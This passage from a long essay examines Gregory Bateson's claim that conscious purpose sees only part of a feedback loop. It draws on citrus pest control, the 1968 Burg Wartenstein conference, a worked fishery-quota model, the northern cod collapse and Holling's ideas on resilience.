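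The model unrealistically assumes that predators never get full and pests never run short of leaves. Correcting those two faults changes the numbers but not the direction of the result, because predators that die faster still need more prey to replace their losses. The result does require that the predators eat little besides this pest. Timing also matters when the grower sprays only once. *Major open problems in chaos theory and nonlinear dynamics* (2013) states that a single application can reduce both populations if it comes when both are fairly large, while badly timed spraying can bring the pests back in greater numbers, even if it kills only pests. D'Ancona's figures are shares of the landed catch, so a wartime change in where or how people fished could also have affected them.

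### The beetle and the spray

California's citrus growers have seen the loop closed on purpose, broken by accident, and broken again by people who knew about it.

The cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect, appeared in Menlo Park around 1868. By 1886 it was ruining the new orange groves around Los Angeles, and some growers burned their trees. UC Riverside's *Cottony-Cushion Scale* describes the remedy. Charles Riley, the government's chief entomologist, believed that the insect came from Australia and did no harm there because something ate it. Congress would not pay for foreign travel, so in 1888 Riley's assistant Albert Koebele went to an exhibition in Melbourne as a State Department representative. Koebele sent back a parasitic fly, which Riley thought the best prospect, and a ladybird called the vedalia. The entomologists released 514 of the beetles. Within a year the county's orange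 shipments rose from 700 carloads to 2,000, and by 1890 the beetles had suppressed the scale throughout the state. Apart from salaries, the project cost about $1,500.

Growers began to use DDT on California citrus in 1946, mainly against another insect, the citrus thrips. The scale then returned, and DeBach (1947), in *Cottony cushion scale, vedalia and DDT in central California*, traced the new outbreaks to the loss of its natural enemies. This case is closest to the table row in which the spray kills only predators, because nobody was aiming at the scale. Bartlett and Lagace (1960), in *Interference with the biological control of cottony-cushion scale by insecticides*, reported that insecticide drifting into desert groves from neighboring land disrupted the beetle's control of the scale so badly that growers had to use chemicals against it. Bateson saw the same dependence in Prohibition,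 though the evidence for it is better here.

The story so far supports Bateson's argument, but the dates fit it less well. Ewart and DeBach (1947), in *DDT for control of citrus thrips and citricola scale*, were already warning growers not to spray DDT where the cottony cushion scale occurred. People whose conscious purpose was to protect a commercial crop had found the missing part of the circuit within about a year.

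Later events count more heavily against the idea that blindness is the main trouble. In the 1990s another pest, the California red scale, became resistant to the usual sprays in the San Joaquin Valley. A new compound, pyriproxyfen, worked well against it but was very harmful to ladybirds. Morse, Luck and Grafton-Cardwell (2007), in *The Evolution of Biologically-Based Integrated Pest Management in California Citrus*, recall that growers and researchers heard "an impassioned talk" in 1996 about the outbreaks the compound had caused in South Africa. Growers, advisers and researchers held six meetings in 1997 to discuss it, and decided that they needed it anyway. Early in 1999 the cottony cushion scale flared up in groves that relied on beetles and were near groves where the compound had been used. The treated groves had some protection, because pyriproxyfen also acts on the cottony cushion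 scale.

The people at those meetings learned about the loop from a speaker, without needing a wider consciousness, but they had no reason to count the neighbors' losses as their own. Bateson's example of Mr. Smith explains this better than his analogy of the television set.

### Does purpose have to hide the loop?

There is some evidence that people pursuing a conscious purpose often see only part of the circuit. Morse and colleagues cite a count of articles in the *Journal of Economic Entomology* showing that between 1937 and 1947, the share on the biology of pests and their natural enemies fell from 33 to 17 percent, while the share on testing insecticides rose from 59 to 76 percent. DDT worked so well that researchers across the profession studied less of what else was happening in the field, which is almost exactly the pattern Bateson described in medicine.

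But some people have studied the loop on purpose, because what they wanted depended on it. Koebele went to Australia and D'Ancona went to Volterra for this reason. In the 1980s, so did Californian researchers who worked out a program for the San Joaquin Valley in which growers counted pests, sprayed sparingly, and released 50,000 to 100,000 parasitic wasps per acre each year. The program cut pesticide use, and the fruit was at least as good as before. At its peak in 1997, perhaps 30 percent of the valley's growers took part.

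The argument is flawed because an incomplete view need not be linear. No model or mind can hold everything, but a small sample can still contain a loop. Volterra's model of the orchard leaves out the soil, the weather, the trees and the grower, yet its two short equations capture the loop that matters. A purpose also doesn't have to take the form "B leads to C." A helmsman has a purpose, and he steers by watching what the last turn of the wheel did.

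Bateson could fairly answer that the modeler's purpose also determines the model's boundaries. Riley's plan was a simple chain (find the enemy, ship it, release it), and it helped a great deal that the vedalia eats little except scale insects. Australian officials followed much the same reasoning in 1935 when they released cane toads to eat the beetles in sugarcane. The toads mostly ignored the beetles and became a pest themselves. These cases support a weaker form of Bateson's claim, that people pursuing a purpose tend to overlook the parts of a loop that act slowly, affect other people, or seem unrelated to the goal. This is still a serious criticism, but wider purposes and better measurement might address it, and Bateson did not include them in his list of remedies.

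In 1970 Bateson told a committee of the Hawaii senate that the world had become addicted to DDT and that it was "reasonably certain" that all fish-eating birds were doomed. He had reason to call it an addiction, since manufacturers had invested heavily, insects were becoming immune, and the chemical had killed the animals that used to eat those insects. But the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and ospreys, bald eagles and brown pelicans recovered. Bateson knew of the danger partly because chemists had found DDT in Antarctic penguins, so people had at least some technology for detecting the poison as well as for spreading it.

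### Carbon dioxide and Wynne-Edwards

The paper also discusses what signals a system to stop. A diver holding a breath feels a growing need for air, mainly because carbon dioxide builds up to a level that is still fairly harmless. If the body responded only to a lack of oxygen, the warning would come when it was already failing. A diver who learns to ignore the urge to breathe may black out. Bateson drew the general rule that the controls of living systems must respond to variables that are not harmful in themselves.

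Bateson applied the rule to populations. If hunger is what finally limits a herd, the survivors are half-starved and have damaged the pasture by overgrazing, perhaps permanently. He cited the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who had argued in 1962 that animals avoid this by judging how crowded they are and breeding less, for the good of the group. Most biologists soon rejected the idea because a bird that ignored the crowding and raised more chicks would leave more descendants, so restraint would die out. Biologists have since found conditions under which selection between groups can work, but they are too narrow to explain a general habit of restraint.

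Much of Bateson's argument doesn't depend on Wynne-Edwards. Starvation is a bad way to limit a population whether or not animals have evolved a better one. The breathing reflex example also holds, because ordinary selection favors individuals who don't suffocate. Volterra's loop produces its averages even when the predators eat all they can catch.

The word "must" is not justified, because natural selection has tuned the loops inside a body over a very long time, but a wood does not reproduce, so nothing has tuned its loops in the same way. Bateson held that the unit of survival is the organism plus its environment. This is a sound warning that a species can ruin itself by ruining its surroundings, but as an account of how evolution works it would require selection among ecosystems. It also encourages the belief that nature has a wisdom that meddling destroys. Without that belief, the carbon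 dioxide rule becomes good advice for designers. The citrus program followed it by having growers act when pests reached a set number, before the fruit was seriously damaged.

### Guddemi's defense and Toulmin's assessment

Guddemi would also give up the term "homeostasis" because it suggests that a society or a forest is as tightly unified as a body. Guddemi replaces it with the ecologist C. S. Holling's complex adaptive systems, which have several stable states and may jump abruptly between them. Guddemi argues that such a world should baffle purposeful minds even more than Bateson's did. That is plausible, but the change creates a problem. If an ecosystem has no single steady state to preserve, then upsetting it is not automatically damage, and somebody has to say which state is better and for whom.

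Guddemi also claims support from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compares consciousness to a spotlight in a theater. The comparison fits the idea of a small, selected sample. But Baars also says that consciousness helps detect errors and revise plans, which are both forms of feedback.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin reviewed Bateson's later book *Mind and Nature* in The New York Review of Books in April 1980. He compared Bateson to a frontier scout who brings back rumors and rock samples, "not all of which are fool's gold." Toulmin thought Bateson had grasped the important point that scientists study the world from inside it and affect what they study. But he also found the book shrill and scolding, and thought Bateson would have done more good by engaging his opponents closely.

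Two of Toulmin's criticisms of Bateson also apply to the 1968 paper, although he was not discussing it. He objected that Bateson still pictured perception as a set of inner images of outer events, an idea inherited from Descartes, when evolutionary thinking should have led him to treat perceiving as something an animal does in order to get along. The "screen of consciousness" has the same problem, since it likens perceiving to passively watching a screen rather than to feeling for a light switch, where a person acts, senses the result and tries again. Toulmin also held that scientists may approach the same events with many legitimate purposes, and that the different styles of description these produce do not conflict. On that view, the picture a purpose gives is partial but not necessarily false, and the remedy for one narrow purpose is to have several. The University of California applied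 this kind of remedy by having a separate department of biological control, which, according to Morse and colleagues, did much to keep research on natural enemies in citrus going through the DDT years.

### The correctives

Bateson thought love was the most important remedy for the partial view of conscious purpose. He borrowed the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between "I-Thou" relations, in which one meets another as a whole being, and "I-It" relations, in which one deals with a thing. He thought a person might have an I-Thou relation with a society or an ecosystem. His next remedy was the arts and humanities, which engage more of the mind than a person is conscious of. He then listed contact with animals and the natural world, which breeds wisdom "perhaps—sometimes," and finally religion, on which he did not elaborate. He was warier of the drugs then in fashion. In London he said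 that letting unconscious material gush out merely exchanges one partial view of the self for another.

Bateson hardly argued for any of this, and it is a weak way of getting information. A grower who loved the orchard would still not have known that DDT killed the vedalia until somebody counted the beetles. Taking up poetry to treat excessive purpose is also a problem, because doing so is itself purposeful. Guddemi calls this a "Taoist double bind."

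The correctives make more sense as reasons for restraint. Guddemi quotes the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who held that knowledge can never replace respect when dealing with ecosystems, because no model will predict what to do in every case. Someone who values a grove for more than its yield may hesitate to use a spray whose effects nobody can foresee, and may mind if it harms the grove next door. The drawback is that in 1997 such restraint would have meant turning down pyriproxyfen while the red scale was spreading and the older sprays were failing.

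## The 1968 conference at Burg Wartenstein

From 17 to 24 July 1968, Bateson met with a small group at Burg Wartenstein, a castle in the hills south of Vienna, and asked them how people could deliberately restrain conscious purpose. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropological research, owned the castle and held meetings there every summer. It usually circulated papers beforehand and kept the sessions for discussion. The group started from Bateson's position paper, which claimed that people acting on conscious purpose see only part of the circuit.

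*Computers and the Mechanics of Communication* (Cardone, 2015) lists five of the participants: Bateson, Gordon Pask, the biologist Barry Commoner, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the computer scientist Anatol Holt. Mary Catherine Bateson, a linguist and the daughter of Bateson and Margaret Mead, also took part. Five others probably did too: the psychologist Fred Attneave, the mathematics educator Gertrude Hendrix, the philosopher W. T. Jones, the psychiatrist Bernard Raxlen and Guy Brenton. They are among the twenty names on the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *The Moral and Aesthetic Structure of Human Adaptation*, an undated page named after the 1969 sequel, but not on the foundation's dated list of fifteen for that year. Jones was certainly at the castle in the summer of 1968, because the foundation's *World Views* lists him as the organizer of another symposium there that August,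 which both Batesons attended.

The conference had no proceedings volume, as Guddemi notes. Mary Catherine Bateson instead wrote *Our Own Metaphor* (1972), which she subtitled a personal account. Kirkus Reviews (1972) admired its "novelistic suspense" and the way it conveyed how the group behaved as well as what it discussed. S-USIH's *Book Review* (2018), a review of Anthony Chaney's study of Gregory Bateson, opens with a scene that almost certainly comes from *Our Own Metaphor*, in which he speaks "slumped heavily in his seat and choosing his words carefully." A transcript would have omitted such details, but Mary Catherine Bateson was the chairman's daughter and chose which remarks to include. Her book is good evidence of the mood and of the kinds of argument people made, and weaker evidence of whose arguments were stronger. The participants' own publications are a useful check.

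### Fertilizer, brainstems and mobiles

Commoner was studying nitrogen fertilizer at the time, and *The Closing Circle* (1971) gives his full argument. American farmers used about 11,000 tons of fertilizer nitrogen in 1949 and about 57,000 tons in 1968 to grow the same amount of crops. Commoner attributed the increase to a loop in which intensive cropping used up humus, the organic matter that stores nitrogen and keeps soil porous. Roots then took up fertilizer less efficiently, so farmers applied more, and the surplus washed into rivers and lakes, where it fed algae. No farmer could easily cut back alone, because prices had adjusted to the higher yields. Commoner compared the fertilizer to an addictive drug, much as Bateson did with DDT.

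The first bags of fertilizer on a field raise the yield more than later ones do, even on excellent soil, so output per ton of fertilizer falls as use rises. The figures therefore don't prove that the soil was failing. The loop didn't run away either, since American nitrogen use leveled off around 1980 while corn yields kept climbing. But surplus nitrogen still feeds a large zone of oxygen-starved water in the Gulf of Mexico every summer.

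McCulloch, who had chaired the Macy conferences, was studying the reticular formation, a core of the brainstem. He thought it commits the whole animal to one activity at a time, such as sleeping, eating or fleeing. Each small region of this core receives only a sample of the incoming signals, and none is permanently in charge. In a computer model that McCulloch built with William Kilmer and Jay Blum, the regions compare their estimates and adjust them until a majority favors the same activity. Under this principle, which McCulloch called redundancy of potential command, whichever part has the most important information takes the lead for the moment.

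This model is awkward for Bateson's argument. Each part has a partial view, yet the whole can choose well because the views differ and correct each other. Bateson could reply that purpose biases the sample, and the model would fail if every region had the same bias. The remedy would then be a greater variety of purposes, as Toulmin's criticism implied.

Pask had just built the *Colloquy of Mobiles*, a set of goal-seeking machines that went on show in London in August 1968. Two "male" figures hung from the ceiling and projected beams of light, and three "female" figures carried mirrors. A male could satisfy its programmed drive only when a female reflected the beam back to the right part of its body. Visitors could join in with flashlights and mirrors. Each machine had a goal but could not reach it by a straight chain of means and ends, because the last step depended on another machine with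 its own goal.

### Holt at the blackboard

Holt knew Bateson through his mother, Claire Holt, an expert on Balinese dance who had worked with Bateson and Mead. Cardone quotes a scene in which Holt wrote the number two on the board as an Arabic and a Roman numeral, once tiny and once huge. He told the group that it was a profound illusion to think one could systematically separate a representation from what it represents, and that a symbol was nothing apart from its uses.

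This claim is hard to accept for arithmetic, since a sum comes out the same in either kind of numeral, but it is more convincing for organizations. Cardone's example is a perfect fax of a hundred-dollar bill, which nobody would accept as a transfer of money.

Holt also offered a notation, the Petri net. Carl Adam Petri, a German computer scientist, had laid the groundwork in a 1962 dissertation, and Holt named the diagrams after him. Circles stand for conditions and bars for events. Arrows run to each event from the conditions it requires, and from the event to the conditions it brings about. A dot marks each condition that currently holds. An event can happen only when every condition leading into it has a dot. When it happens, it removes those dots and places new ones on the conditions it brings about.

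Cardone reproduces a net Holt drew in 1976 for a pipeline that passes bits through two stages, each of which can hold one bit. Its behavior can be described in four cases.

| First stage | Second stage | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | A new bit enters |
| Full | Empty | The bit moves to the second stage |
| Empty | Full | A new bit enters, or the old one leaves, in either order |
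| Full | Full | The old bit leaves |

In the third case the two events share no condition, so neither has to wait for the other. In the fourth, the first stage must wait until the second has emptied. Bits travel forward through the pipeline while permission to send them travels backward. Tracing a message from sender to receiver would show only the forward arc, but the net cannot be drawn correctly without the return path. Holt held that information, like electric current, needs a circuit to flow over.

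The notation was a practical answer to part of Bateson's complaint, and engineers still use it to find where a system of machines might jam. It also suited Holt's preference for processes over things. Bateson liked to repeat Holt's idea for a bumper sticker, "Stamp out nouns." But a Petri net contains only the return paths that somebody thought to draw. An orange grower who didn't know about the vedalia beetle could have drawn a correct net of spraying and picking that left the beetle out.

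Holt and McCulloch gave different accounts of what a machine could be. McCulloch had helped originate the idea that a network of simple switches can carry out the logic of thought. Holt came to argue that only people in roles can act in the full sense, because a machine cannot take responsibility. His argument fits Bateson's worry about officials who obey computers, but it does not address whether the computer's advice is good.

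### Correcting purpose on purpose

In the scene that S-USIH quotes, someone complains that the group keeps "funking the dynamics," or shying away from them. Bateson admits that their own language may represent the ways of thinking "which are likely to destroy us." He sees nothing to do except keep working, and offers ten percent of the conference's time for shouting about things they don't like.

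This exchange arises from a difficulty with purposive action, which picks out arcs and so tends to damage the systems it acts on. Somebody ought to correct the damage, but setting out to correct it is also a purposive action and will tend to pick out arcs too. The group may therefore add to the harm by acting, but the harm continues if it does nothing.

Bateson had personal reasons to take this seriously. According to Guddemi, his part in covert operations during the Second World War left him deeply disillusioned with deception, even in a war he thought justified. In the 1950s he saw people defend lobotomy as in the patient's interest. He thought the techniques of public relations and activist politics, whichever side used them, could destroy delicate understandings between people. In the London lecture he retold the Fall as the story of two apes who stack boxes to reach a fruit and become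 almost drunk with the success of their planning. Guddemi adds that people who want to save the environment can get carried away by planning in the same way.

Taken strictly, the dilemma fails because it assumes that every purposive correction does more harm than leaving things alone, a stronger claim than Bateson's position paper made. A bather who keeps overshooting the temperature they want can correct the problem by deliberately turning the tap less. Doing nothing also has consequences, since everyone else goes on spraying and fertilizing.

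Commoner had already helped make such a correction. In 1958 he and other citizens and scientists in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to test for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests that the body stores in bones and teeth much as it stores calcium. The amounts rose steeply in children born during the years of heavy testing. The survey added to public pressure for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up testing in the atmosphere. Levels fell in the teeth of children born later.

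The survey was purposive throughout, but unlike spraying an orchard, it did not force any variable up or down. It measured an invisible effect of the tests and reported it to people who could object, which gave the system feedback it had lacked. Much of Bateson's warning still holds, because the treaty dealt with the strontium but left the rivalry in place. The three governments moved their tests underground and kept improving their weapons.

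### A group as a model

Mary Catherine Bateson's title offers a different answer. A metaphor, as she used the word, carries a set of relationships from one thing to another. A person, a lake and a society are all systems of many interlocking loops, so people can use themselves as models of what is around them if they have enough diversity within them to match the relationships outside. She valued poetry as a kind of knowledge because it gives people access to complexity in themselves that they are not usually conscious of.

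Kirkus Reviews saw the conference itself, with its "interaction and diversity and tolerance," as a model for the thinking that might help save the world. A dozen people around a table can split into camps that provoke each other, which is schismogenesis on a small scale, but they can also notice this within the hour and try something else. The best feature of this idea is that nobody has to redesign a society from outside, and the people who make a correction see its effects soon enough to learn from them.

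People can't apply what they learn from introspection to a larger system, such as a lake, without checking how far a person resembles that system. The likeness fails at an important point, because a person with a fever has a normal temperature to return to and a lake has no such normal state. Introspection therefore can't show how much nitrate is too much, but it may still prompt people to ask where an effect goes next and whether it returns.

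Groups also don't reliably pool what their members know. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), in which groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83 percent of the groups picked the best candidate. When the same information was divided among the members, fewer than a quarter did, because the students mostly discussed what they already had in common. Their discussion was a skewed sample of what the group knew, much like the sample Bateson described within a single mind.

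The participants at Burg Wartenstein also had little to lose by being wise. The citrus growers who chose pyriproxyfen had discussed their decision too, but other people would bear much of its cost. Better conversation might have made the growers more considerate. A rule that charged them for their neighbors' losses would have been more dependable, but someone would have had to design it on purpose.

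So the title's answer avoids the problem for small groups and for inquiry, but helps little with decisions that bind people who took no part in them. Bateson did not conclude that people should do nothing. He had joined Mead in the postwar movement against nuclear war, and he later lobbied the Hawaii senate about DDT. But he offered no test for telling a justified intervention from another stacked box. Commoner ran for president in 1980 and won about 0.3 percent of the vote.

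### The second meeting and after

Bateson organized a follow-up at the castle from 19 to 28 July 1969, on "The Moral and Aesthetic Structure of Human Adaptation." The Wenner-Gren Foundation lists fifteen participants, among them Commoner, Holt, McCulloch, Pask and both Batesons. The subject had moved from what is wrong with purpose to the correctives at the end of Bateson's position paper. (On the second day two Americans landed on the Moon, the end of a very long chain of means and ends that worked, though the Moon does not adapt to being landed on.)

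Two of the people on the 1969 list had thought about regulation that does not take the form "do B to get D." The English administrator Geoffrey Vickers had argued in *The Art of Judgment* (1965) that most policy consists of keeping relationships within acceptable limits over time, and that it is wrong to describe it all as the pursuit of goals. Roy Rappaport had studied the Tsembaga of New Guinea, who periodically slaughter most of their pigs to repay their ancestors. According to Rappaport, they hold the festival when the herd has grown burdensome and begun to raid the gardens, so the ritual protects the gardens although its stated purpose is to pay a debt. If that is right, people can correct a system without setting out to do so. But Rappaport had seen only one festival, and the evidence that the cycle regulates itself is not much better than Bateson's evidence about the naven.

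*A Sacred Unity*, a posthumous collection of Bateson's work, includes a short essay on each meeting. The essay written for the 1969 meeting appears under health, ethics, aesthetics and the sacred, and "Our Own Metaphor: Nine Years After," a 1977 retrospective, appears with the essays on epistemology, the study of how we come to know things. In *Angels Fear* (1987), which Mary Catherine Bateson completed from his drafts, he returned to the problem of correcting purpose through Coleridge's Ancient Mariner. The dead albatross drops from the sailor's neck when he blesses the water snakes "unaware." Bateson thought the bird would have stayed there if the sailor had blessed the snakes in order to get rid of it.

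In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such cases states that are essentially by-products, meaning that people can reach them only while aiming at something else. Nobody becomes spontaneous by trying hard to be, for example. Some of these states can be brought about indirectly, as when a person who can't fall asleep at will darkens the room. Bateson's love and reverence may well be states of this kind, which would explain why a program to instill them seems bound to fail. Reducing the nitrate in a river is different, because a farmer can do it deliberately by using less fertilizer.

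## Maximizing one variable and losing room to adjust

In October 1970 Bateson chaired a five-day conference on "Restructuring the Ecology of a Great City," with planners from the office of New York Mayor John Lindsay. His paper for it, "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization," adds to the 1968 argument an explanation of how a policy can succeed for years while using up a system's capacity to survive a shock.

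### The acrobat's arms

Following Ashby, Bateson described a living system as a set of linked variables, each with an upper and a lower limit. Crossing either limit leads to discomfort, illness and finally death. Flexibility is the room a variable has left to move before it reaches a limit. When a variable is close to a limit, the system is "up tight" in that respect, a phrase Bateson borrowed from the youth culture of the time.

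Bateson compared a healthy system to an acrobat on a high wire. The acrobat stays on the wire only by constantly changing other things, such as the position and speed of the arms. If somebody ties the arms, the acrobat falls. Similarly, the speed of Watt's engine holds steady only while the valve is free to move.

When one variable has little room to adjust, the variables linked to it lose room too. If a city's roads are full at rush hour, for example, planners can hardly add housing, move a school or dig up a water main without making the traffic worse. Bateson's example was an overpopulated society that looks for more food, roads and houses to make the crowding comfortable, which allows more crowding.

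He also called a budget of flexibility "fractionating," unlike a budget of money, which is subtractive. He did not explain the term, but he probably meant that losses multiply. If ten independent variables each lose a tenth of their range, the system keeps only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, of its original combinations.

Bateson thought that unused room to adjust rarely lasts, because many parts of a society are positive feedback loops that expand to fill it. A planner who creates such room must therefore also defend it, and Bateson admitted that the planner's recommendations on this point "must be tyrannical." Using the room regularly also preserves it, just as exercise that pushes the body to extremes keeps its limits wide.

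Bateson says that the loss of flexibility is "more surely lethal" when people choose their actions to maximize single variables. That sentence appears in the 1972 book but not in the paper's 1971 printing in Radical Software, a magazine about video. Bateson gave no proof, but the arithmetic is easy for one simple case.

Bateson had already applied similar ideas to the whole world in "The Roots of Ecological Crisis," the Hawaii senate testimony in which he warned about DDT. He traced every current threat to human survival to technology, population growth and mistaken ideas about nature, each of which feeds itself and the other two. He thought disaster required all three, so correcting any one would prevent it. He called population growth the most important problem, blamed it on the control of epidemics and infant deaths, and listed famine and war among nature's corrections. His account of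 population growth has aged badly. The world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s and now grows by less than 1 percent, mainly because people have fewer children. Birth rates have usually fallen after more children began to survive, a correcting loop that Bateson's diagram omitted.

### A fishery with no slack

Imagine a stock of fish in a bay that can hold 1,000 of them. When there are $N$ fish, the stock grows in a year by

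$$0.4N\left(1 - \frac{N}{1000}\right).$$

A small fish stock grows slowly because few fish are breeding, and a large one grows slowly because food is scarce. Growth peaks at 100 fish a year when the stock is 500, half its maximum size. Fishery managers call this peak the maximum sustainable yield. A quota of 100 looks ideal because the boats take exactly what the stock adds.

Now a bad year leaves 450 fish. They add 99, the boats take 100, and 449 remain. The stock has lost one fish, which seems harmless, but the yearly change under this quota is

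$$0.4N\left(1 - \frac{N}{1000}\right) - 100 = -0.0004\,(N - 500)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so under this quota the stock can shrink but never grow, and it shrinks faster the further it is from 500.

| Years after the bad year | Fish left | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 99 |
| 10 | 438 | 98 |
| 20 | 418 | 97 |
| 30 | 380 | 94 |
| 40 | 282 | 81 |
| 45 | 139 | 48 |
| 47 | 18 | 7 |

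In the forty-eighth year, the boats can't fill the quota and the stock is gone. A survey accurate to within 10 percent would miss all of the first decade's loss. More than half of the decline comes in the last six years.

With a quota of 80, the catch equals the stock's growth at two stock sizes, 724 and 276 fish. Between these sizes, the stock grows by more than the boats take, so it climbs back toward 724. Below 276, it collapses. A stock of 724 can therefore lose up to about 447 fish in a disaster and still recover. For any quota $q$ up to 100, this margin is $1000\sqrt{1 - q/100}$.

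| Quota | Stock settles at | Stock collapses below | Room between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 724 | 276 | 447 |
| 90 | 658 | 342 | 316 |
| 95 | 612 | 388 | 224 |
| 99 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Raising the quota from 99 to 100 reduces the room to adjust by 100 fish, as much as raising it from 0 to 19 does. This supports Bateson's claim about maximizing, at least for a fixed quota.

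Taking a fixed share of the stock gives the same yield without the danger. If the boats take 20 percent each year, the stock also settles at 500 and the catch at 100. After the bad year they take 90 of the 450 fish, and the stock begins to recover. So people can aim at a maximum safely if the catch varies with the stock, but they need a good count. If scientists believe there are twice as many fish as there are, the boats take 40 percent of the real stock. The stock can't grow that fast at any size, so it falls from 500 to 154 in ten years.

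### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador supported catches of roughly 250,000 tonnes a year for the century before 1950. Then European fleets arrived with large offshore trawlers, and the catch reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1970 an international commission began setting quotas at what it believed was the largest catch the stock could sustain. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, the commission overestimated the number of cod and their growth, and the weight of harvestable fish fell by 82 percent between 1962 and 1977.

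Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977. It then aimed to take about a fifth of the fish each year, deliberately less than the estimated maximum, which on paper left the stock room to recover.

But the count was wrong. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* describes a report, prepared for Newfoundland's inshore fishermen in 1986 or 1987, which suggested that the government was overestimating the stock by more than 100 percent. An internal review agreed in 1989, and scientists recommended cutting the quota by half, but the government ignored them. The error arose partly because trawlers' catches per hour stayed high while the stock shrank. The remaining cod gathered in dense groups, which crews could still find with sonar. Inshore fishermen, whose traps stayed in one place, had noticed the decline. Better technology had thus increased people's power over the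 cod while hiding the effects of that power from them.

The government's reluctance to cut quotas fits Bateson's account of how a loss of room to adjust spreads from one variable to others. Officials had often raised quotas to meet economic needs. Many coastal towns had little work except fishing and processing, so a large quota cut would have pushed employment past its limit. When the minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery in July 1992, the spawning stock had fallen to 1 percent of its estimated peak. About 30,000 people lost their jobs.

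How much of this was due to fishing is still in dispute. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* reports wide agreement that overfishing caused the decline of the 1960s and 1970s, but competing explanations for the collapse of the early 1990s. The water was unusually cold at the time, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, became scarce. Schrank and Roy, looking back after twenty years, note that the first explanations were environmental. But a natural shock would not rule out the quotas as a cause, because a stock with less room to adjust can survive only smaller shocks.

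Crosbie announced a two-year closure, but it lasted 32 years. In the imaginary fishery, a stock of 10 left alone would pass 500 within fourteen years. Cod may breed more slowly than the imaginary fish, or something else may have kept their numbers low. Two neighboring stocks remain in worse condition. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026), the federal fisheries department, puts cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence at 30 percent of the level below which it considers a stock critical.

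The province was able to turn to other species. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) reports that its snow crab sales were $708 million in 2025, against $62 million for northern cod. But this did not save the towns whose plants had closed or the people who had moved away.

### Stability and resilience

Holling, whose ecology Guddemi preferred to the idea of homeostasis, had described the same pattern in lakes two decades before the cod fishery closed. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), he separated two properties that ecologists had been treating as one. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance while keeping the same relationships among the system's parts. A system's "domain of attraction" is the set of conditions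 from which it will return. In the fishery with a quota of 80, the domain is every stock size above 276.

Lake Michigan's trout fishery yielded about six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches rose for four years and then fell almost to nothing. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Lampreys were still rare, but the boats were probably already catching as many trout as the population could sustain. Holling thought something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

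That claim is hard to test, and later events suggest that the particular cause mattered. Since 1958, Canada and the United States have used a selective poison to kill young lampreys in the streams where they hatch. Combined with restocking and limits on fishing, this brought back wild trout in Lake Superior. Forcing down one variable helped because the lamprey had arrived recently and little else depended on it.

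One of Holling's examples is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar of the forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. An outbreak needed plenty of mature fir and a run of dry years. The caterpillars then killed most of the mature fir, which let spruce and birch grow until young fir crowded them again. The populations were very unstable, but Holling argued that this instability was why the forest persisted.

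New Brunswick began spraying against the budworm in 1952 to protect the trees that its pulp mills used. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, by Clark, Jones and Holling, treated the problem as a competition between people and an insect for the same forest. Spraying kept the trees alive, but it also preserved the mature fir that the insects fed on, so Holling and other critics feared that the province could never safely stop spraying.

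Later evidence counts against this account. The outbreak faded by the early 1990s. Royama (1984), in *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm*, argued that the insect's numbers follow a slow cycle driven largely by its natural enemies, rather than rising because it escapes them when the fir matures. In 2014, with a new outbreak under way in neighboring Quebec, New Brunswick began treating small areas where numbers were low but rising. MacLean and colleagues (2019) reported that after five years and 420,000 hectares of treatment, the province had far fewer budworms than the adjacent parts of Quebec. The program may only have delayed an outbreak, but it shows that control can work better when people measure carefully and act early.

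### Putting out every fire

Fire suppression is a stronger case for Holling. In 1935 the United States Forest Service told its crews to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. In the dry pine forests of the West, light fires had burned off grass and saplings every decade or two, but nobody had counted this as useful. Without these fires, the saplings grew into thickets that could carry flames to the crowns of the old trees.

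Kreider and colleagues (2024), in *Fire Suppression Makes Wildfires More Severe*, point out that crews put out mild fires easily and fail mainly in hot, dry, windy weather, so the fires that escape are the worst ones. In their simulations, this selection made the average fire more severe even without any extra fuel. A fire service can therefore stop nearly every fire and still leave the forest with more destructive fires on average.

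The argument does not apply to every forest. High in the Rocky Mountains, fires were naturally rare and severe, and a few decades of suppression changed them much less. A warmer, drier climate has also made fires worse across the West.

Some grazing land does not recover when the damage stops. Holling cites a 17-year experiment in the arid West, where grazing and fire prevention had let trees such as mesquite invade the grass. Once the trees were large and dense enough to take most of the water, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back.

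Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, concluded from such cases that managers should, as a general rule, retain "critical types and ranges of natural variation." Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, breaks the argument into steps. Managers simplify a system to one or two outputs, such as timber, and intervene to raise them. This works at first, but it suppresses parts of the system that the managers left out, and the system becomes more vulnerable to shocks. Meanwhile, industries invest in the higher output and demand more control when problems arise. Cox repeats the political scientist James Scott's example of German foresters, who planted a single species and then had to put up nest boxes for the missing birds and have schoolchildren tend transplanted ant colonies.

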